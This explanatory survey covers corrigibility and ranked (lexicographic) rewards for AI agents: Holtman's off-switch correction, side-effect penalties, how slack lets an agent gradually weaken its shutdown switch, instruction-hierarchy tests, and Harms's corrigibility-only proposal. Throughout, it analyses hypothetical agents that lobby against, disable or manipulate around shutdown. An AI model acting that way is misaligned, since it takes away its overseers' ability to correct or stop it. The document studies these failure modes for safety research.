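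If electric cars earn 2 points each after the press, ten cars are worth 20 points both before and after it, and the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 points it lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. Soares and colleagues found the same need for an exact balance in their model of a shutdown button. Fixing the balance in advance is also inflexible, but if people choose the new reward only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby over that choice.

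Holtman therefore builds on Stuart Armstrong's idea of having the agent calculate the correction itself at the moment of the press. Suppose continuing with the old goal would be worth 120 and the new goal is worth 70. Adding a correction of 50 to the new goal's value makes the agent indifferent to the press. If people choose a new goal worth only 40, the correction becomes 80.

In the January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticized Armstrong's earlier version because it doesn't ensure that successors obey the button. Holtman claims to solve this problem and meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, plus a sixth. The proofs cover a large class of "non-hostile" universes, where no outside force is strong enough to break the safety layer. Holtman reports that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. However, a later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably meets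 all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want.

Unlike Nayebi's weights, this approach doesn't depend on a limit to the task reward, because the correction grows with the reward the agent would lose. But it relies on accurate predictions. If the agent calculates a correction of 45 instead of 50, it loses 5 points when people press the button, so it has a small incentive to stop them from pressing it. Nayebi's margins can tolerate a small enough error of this kind. Holtman's simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and has nothing to learn, so the simulations don't test this weakness.

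*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) also converts nearly any goal into a corrigible one, using predictions of the reward the agent would earn if it could prevent updates to its goal without penalty. The method is meant to make agents accept updates without performing worse at their task, a combination that, according to the paper, earlier work had not achieved.

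## What the guarantees imply for training an agent to put corrigibility first

The case for building a corrigibility-first agent by lexicographic training rests on four premises:

1. A designer can express corrigibility as a reward.
2. Training finds the lexicographically optimal policy for that reward and the task reward.
3. The margin that creates ties costs no corrigibility that matters.
4. The trained agent keeps the same order of priorities in situations that its training did not include.

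If all four are true, no task reward, however large, can give the agent a reason to resist correction. The convergence theorems concern the search for the optimum and the size of the margin, but they take the reward as given and assume the agent acts in the environment it learned in. Evidence on the rest comes mostly from related work on agents that limit their side effects and on language models trained with ranked rewards.

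### Expressing corrigibility as a reward

Under a strict order, no lower-ranked reward can outweigh an error in the top reward. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that opening a door lowers the chance of a working off switch by 0.001. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, with a weight of 500 on corrigibility, still opens the door for any task gain above 0.5, whereas an agent with a strict order never opens it if it has any other option.

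Omissions from the corrigibility reward are more dangerous than false alarms. If the reward tracks only whether the switch works, persuading the operator not to press it doesn't reduce the reward. Honest and manipulative plans then earn the same corrigibility reward, and the agent picks whichever is better for the task.

Safety penalties have failed in similar ways. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalties for side effects can reward an agent for preventing any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. They traced such incentives to the choice of baseline state, to which the penalty compares the world, and the choice of how to measure deviation from it. An agent that ranks such a penalty first might interfere whenever people try to do something irreversible.

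A reward can also define corrigibility too literally. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a captain who tells a spaceship's AI to deactivate while it is repairing the life-support system. A corrigible AI would mention the repair and offer to finish it first. An AI whose highest-priority reward is for immediate shutdown would switch itself off without warning the captain.

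Safety rewards can be calculated from the state of the environment instead of written by hand. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) did this for agents that should disturb their surroundings as little as possible. A potential-based reward is the change in some score of the state at each step, so apart from discounting, a disturbance has no net effect on the total reward if the agent later undoes it. The experiments compared several ways of choosing actions based on lexicographic ordering with ordinary Q-learning. Each test environment had a reward for the agent to learn from and a separate measure of what the designer wanted. Noisy value estimates caused problems for the lexicographic methods.

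However, a low-impact agent is not necessarily corrigible, because it can ignore a request to shut down and still leave its surroundings unchanged.

Another approach is to learn the safety reward from people. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, tested this with an agent that crosses a grid with puddles. Each fast move has a movement penalty of 1 and each slow move a penalty of 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which has a separate penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The agent learns the splash penalties from human approval, corrections or demonstrations, or by exploring. Its first priority is to reach the goal with the lowest total movement penalty, and the slack is how much extra movement penalty it may accept to avoid splashing.

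They also show how to calculate the slack needed to avoid all side effects. The planner solves the task twice, once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, and the slack is the difference in cost. Suppose the best route has ten moves, three of them through puddles. Driving fast throughout has a cost of 10, and slowing down for the puddles raises it to 13. If no detour has a lower cost than that, the required slack is 3. If the task is impossible without side effects, the user has to choose a slack.

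The agent can easily misread some of this feedback. In one version, it compares its plan with human demonstrations and assumes that any action of its own that differs from the human's has side effects. If a person turns left out of habit, the agent will conclude that turning right is harmful. With side effects ranked second, this mistake can reduce task performance by no more than the slack. If avoiding side effects ranked strictly first, the agent might abandon the task to avoid turning right.

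Putting the task first, with slack, therefore limits the damage from a wrong safety signal, while putting safety first limits the damage from a wrong task reward. Supporters of corrigibility-first agents can reply that a wrong task reward is the greater danger, and that an agent that accepts correction lets its designers repair the safety signal too. But the designers can do this only if the fault isn't in the part of the reward that makes the agent accept correction. Narrow safety signals, such as whether the agent stays inside a sandbox, are easier to check, but they leave the agent more ways to resist correction when doing so helps with the task.

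### Learning without disabling the switch

Skalse and colleagues note that their convergence theorem requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. If the agent can disable its off switch, that action is included. Consider an agent with four actions that explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, which meets their conditions. In its first million visits to a state where it can disable the switch, it will do so three or four times on average by exploration alone, and it will never stop doing so completely.

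As with LA2C, permanently disabling the switch breaks the theorem's condition unless something restores the switch, as a simulator does at the start of each run.

Simulation makes the attempts harmless, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. If the agent can tell the two apart, facing a real switch is a different state from facing a simulated one. The agent has tried no actions in the real state, so the theorem doesn't determine what it will do there.

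A designer can also forbid the known ways of disabling the switch, much as hand-written rules can replace a learned objective in Li and Czarnecki's driving agent. The agent then doesn't need to try them, but the rules cover only the methods the designer has thought of.

Training a large model can't meet the condition. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, but training can't visit every text even once. Developers who want ranked objectives in such models therefore use approximations, some of which don't preserve the ranking.

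### Ranked rewards for language models

*SPA* (2025) describes putting harmlessness before helpfulness as a lexicographic problem. It concludes that fully optimizing harmlessness before starting on helpfulness is infeasible, and instead trains on selected pairs of better and worse replies. *RL-Struct* (2025) approximates a lexicographic order with a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for valid formatting and 0.5 for correct content. Training therefore favors a change that makes an additional 10 percent of outputs invalid if it makes an additional 30 percent correct.

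*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals. A judge model checks nine items, five of them primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary, such as length and writing quality. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and describes a strict hierarchy in which primary objectives come first. The reward is the number of primary items met if that number is at least four, and otherwise the number of all items met. The table lists some possible proposals from best to worst by the strict order:

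| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

The formula does not enforce the order. A proposal that fails two primary items can earn more than a perfect one, and fixing one of the two failures lowers its reward from 7 to 4. Secondary items also count only when primary ones fail, which is the reverse of using them to break ties. Multiplying the number of satisfied primary items by 5 and adding the number of satisfied secondary ones would rank finished proposals correctly.

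In tests with feedback from a judge, the trained model's revised proposals still met more primary items than the original model's, an average of 3.2 compared with 2.7. But this is weak evidence for lexicographic rewards. The trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 primary items, so during training the reward was probably often the plain sum of all nine items.

A weighted sum can fail even when it gives the main objective a reasonable weight. Many language models learn by writing several answers to the same question. The advantage of an answer is how far its reward is above the group's average, measured in standard deviations, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. With two rewards, the usual method adds the two advantages. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large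 secondary advantage can then give the sum the opposite sign from the primary advantage, a problem it calls "advantage priority inversion".

Their method, PAPO, adds the advantages only when they agree. When they conflict, it shrinks the primary advantage without letting it change sign:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left(1 - \tanh\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the secondary objective, and $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the conflict gets stronger. For example, suppose correctness ranks above brevity, $\alpha$ is 1, and the model writes four answers. Two are correct but too long, one is wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long:

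| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Plain sum | PAPO | PAPO, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long (two answers) | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, short | −1.00 | 1.73 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, too long | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.41 |

The plain sum ranks the short wrong answer above the correct ones. PAPO ranks the correct answers higher, and Yuan and colleagues prove that it always ranks answers with a positive primary advantage above those with a negative one. But the training algorithm then subtracts the group's average (last column), which can make a negative advantage positive. In this example, training therefore makes the short wrong answer slightly more likely.

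PAPO also doesn't enforce a strict order among replies on the same side of the average. Suppose safety ranks above helpfulness, and a reply has an advantage of 1 for safety and −1 for helpfulness. Its combined advantage before centering is 0.24, while a less safe reply with advantages of 0.5 and 1 gets 1.5.

In practice, PAPO protected the main objective better than a plain sum. On six sets of mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.4 percent correct before training, 51.0 percent after training with the sum, and 59.9 percent after training with PAPO. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit, 87.6 percent against 81.2. In a test on image-and-text models, with safety ranked above helpfulness, PAPO improved safety and kept the models helpful.

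*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* reports a similar failure in a larger model. Training with equal weights on correctness, reasoning quality and brevity cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1 to 55.9 percent. Raising the weight on correctness to 25 brought accuracy back to 70.0 percent. The paper's method, which sends each answer to the specialist for its most important fault, reached 74.8 percent with four specialists, almost matching the best specialist's accuracy.

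As a result, two lower priorities, efficiency and verification of the reasoning, ended slightly below their starting levels. These results come from a single training run. The paper also acknowledges that strict priorities can starve later specialists. In a corrigibility-first agent, starvation would mean poor task performance, which would give the developer a reason to loosen the order.

### What the margin gives away

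A margin of $\tau$ per action can add up to a total loss of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent may come close to that limit because it chooses whichever action within the margin is best for its task. If shortcuts that weaken oversight tend to help with the task, the agent will take them whenever they fall within the margin. These losses all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random errors might.

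The losses can also lower the standard for later decisions, because an agent with slack compares each action with the best one still available. Suppose the off switch works with probability 1.00, nobody repairs it, and each decision offers a useful action that lowers this probability by 0.02. With a slack of 0.02, the agent takes the first such action, and the probability falls to 0.98. That is now the best it can achieve, so at the next decision it may go down to 0.96. After 20 decisions, the probability is 0.60, although no single action lowered it by more than the slack.

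A fixed threshold of 0.95 would stop the decline, because once the probability reached 0.95, any action that lowered it would fail the threshold. But a threshold requires the designer to know what is attainable, and the Q-learning version has the failures that Tercan and Prabhu found. A limit on the total loss over a run would also help, but only if the agent or its training process tracks what it has already lost.

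Removing the margin doesn't solve the problem either, because without ties the task would have almost no influence.

Language-model developers often avoid numerical margins by using yes-or-no labels, which produce exact ties. A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains on pairs of replies with safety labels. If both replies are harmless, the more helpful one is marked as preferred, and otherwise the safer one is. Helpfulness therefore influences training without a tolerance or slack.

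But a label that depends on a cutoff also contains a margin. Suppose a classifier labels a reply harmless when its estimated chance of causing harm is below 5 percent. Replies with chances of 4.9 percent and 0.1 percent then tie, and the model learns to prefer whichever is more helpful. If the riskier kind is usually more helpful, 1,000 conversations could lead to 49 harmful replies instead of one. The same would happen with a label such as "does not interfere with oversight".

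### When the top objective stops improving

In the Intersection experiment, agents that could not learn to avoid collisions still learned to reach their destination. Skalse and colleagues regard this as a graceful failure. For some products it would be, since a useful system that is no safer than before may be better than a useless one. For corrigibility it may be the worst outcome, because the agent would resist shutdown as much as an untrained one but would be much more capable.

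The policy-gradient algorithm protects only the value that the top objective has reached, so it treats an agent that has failed to learn corrigibility the same as one that is already as corrigible as possible.

Training language models on groups of answers can cause the same problem. If every answer in a group is equally bad on the primary objective, all the primary advantages are zero, and PAPO's formula leaves only the secondary advantage. A group of four wrong answers then trains the model only to be brief. Similarly, if every sampled response resisted shutdown equally, training would improve only the model's task performance.

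*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* avoids this by judging correctness in absolute terms. A wrong answer goes to the correctness specialist even when all the other answers are wrong too. The method requires a specialist that already does well on the top objective, and such a model may not exist for corrigibility.

A threshold can also prevent the failure. Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm works on the first objective that is below its threshold, so an agent that never reaches the required level of corrigibility never trains on its task. A threshold that is too high therefore produces a useless agent, which is safer than a capable agent that resists correction.

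A trained agent can fail in the same way in a new situation. If its corrigibility estimates there are uninformative, so that all actions tie on corrigibility, the agent will choose by the task objective alone. It would be applying its priorities in the correct order, but using bad estimates.

### Whether language models keep a stated order

Separate research tests whether language models follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. Developers usually rank their own instructions, in the system message, above the user's, and both above text returned by tools such as web searches. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following this ranking from ordinary instruction following, because the ranking determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. The ranking resembles a lexicographic order over yes-or-no goals, since the model should still follow the lower-priority instruction when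 the two are compatible.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 kinds of conflict between the system message and the user's message, such as conflicts over the language or format of a reply. It compared how often each model obeyed the system message with how often it followed the same instruction when both conflicting instructions came from the user. Three models gave the system message extra authority, with scores from +0.19 to +0.45. Two showed no clear effect, and three followed the system message less often than the comparison predicted, with scores from −0.15 to −0.29. Two of those last three almost never obeyed the system message when the user's message imitated a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules.

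Most of these models are small enough for researchers to run themselves, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. The largest Gemma 4 model had the highest score of all eight models, while the smallest Gemma 4 model showed no clear effect.

Whether a model obeys the ranking of competing instructions can also depend on features that are irrelevant to that ranking. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests this with 78,894 cases in which the instructions may be in any of six languages. The ranking doesn't depend on the language, so a model that had fully learned it would obey it equally well in all six.

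Training can directly teach a model which instructions take priority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about priority before they answer. For this training, another model rewrote half of the users' requests to conflict with the system message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, with ten pairs that can conflict, and requires a larger preference margin for more serious violations.

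According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which ones a higher-ranked instruction overrides, and act on the rest. To obey a shutdown request, an agent must likewise recognize the request and its source, rank it above the task, and stop. An agent with the right priorities could still fail if it doesn't recognize an unusual message as a shutdown request.

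These tests are only indirect evidence about corrigibility. The conflicts over language and format give a model little reason to resist, while shutdown could prevent an agent from completing its task at all. Many tests also don't let the model act. *IH-Benchmark* notes that an earlier test, IHEval, uses tool calls written in advance instead of letting the model choose them in an environment that changes in response.

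### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, which removes the need for a ranking. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Harms calls these people the principal. If the principal asks for a cup of coffee, the agent brings it because following instructions is part of being corrigible. Since there is no separate task reward, the designer doesn't have to choose weights, a tolerance or slack.

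Harms's main argument is that training will give an agent only an approximation of the intended goal, and a mostly corrigible agent would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws. With most other goals, an agent that has learned a slightly wrong version will resist correction, because correction makes it less likely to get what it wants. Harms also expects corrigibility to be easier to learn than human values because it is a simpler concept.

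Adding other top-level goals weakens this argument. For example, if an agent learns to value corrigibility and ethics equally, its flawed idea of ethics may give it a reason to deceive people who try to correct that idea. A strict order would in theory prevent this, because the lower goal could never justify resisting correction, but only if training produces that order. An agent that learned only an approximate order, or used a margin, would still have a second goal to defend.

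An agent with a single goal still faces some trade-offs. It must decide how long to delay a task while it checks that the principal understands the consequences, or whether to finish a repair before shutting down. These choices require priorities within the definition of corrigibility, so the designer still has to solve part of the ranking problem. The designer must also express the goal correctly and ensure that it carries over to new situations.

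Harms's own attempt at a formal definition shows how difficult this is. The formula measured the principal's power by taking the expected value over imagined cases where the principal's actions expressed values other than the principal's own, then subtracting the expected value over cases where actions and values matched. An agent could raise its score by obeying in the first kind of case and making the world as bad as possible in the second. Since people usually act on their own values, the agent would nearly always do the latter. Harms withdrew the formula about a year after publishing it and reported that none of the researchers who had read the work seemed to have noticed the flaw.

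Harms also became less confident that developers could make a nearly corrigible agent fully corrigible step by step. Such an agent might behave almost perfectly and still need a completely different design. Developers might also remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it, and then have nothing left to guide them. Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising target.

Misuse is another risk. A purely corrigible agent would check that its principal understood the consequences of building a biological weapon, but would build one if the principal insisted. An agent that ranked a ban on such weapons above corrigibility would refuse, but its designers might then be unable to correct a mistake in the ban.

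Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, reported that there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the approach in practice. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligent system behave any better.
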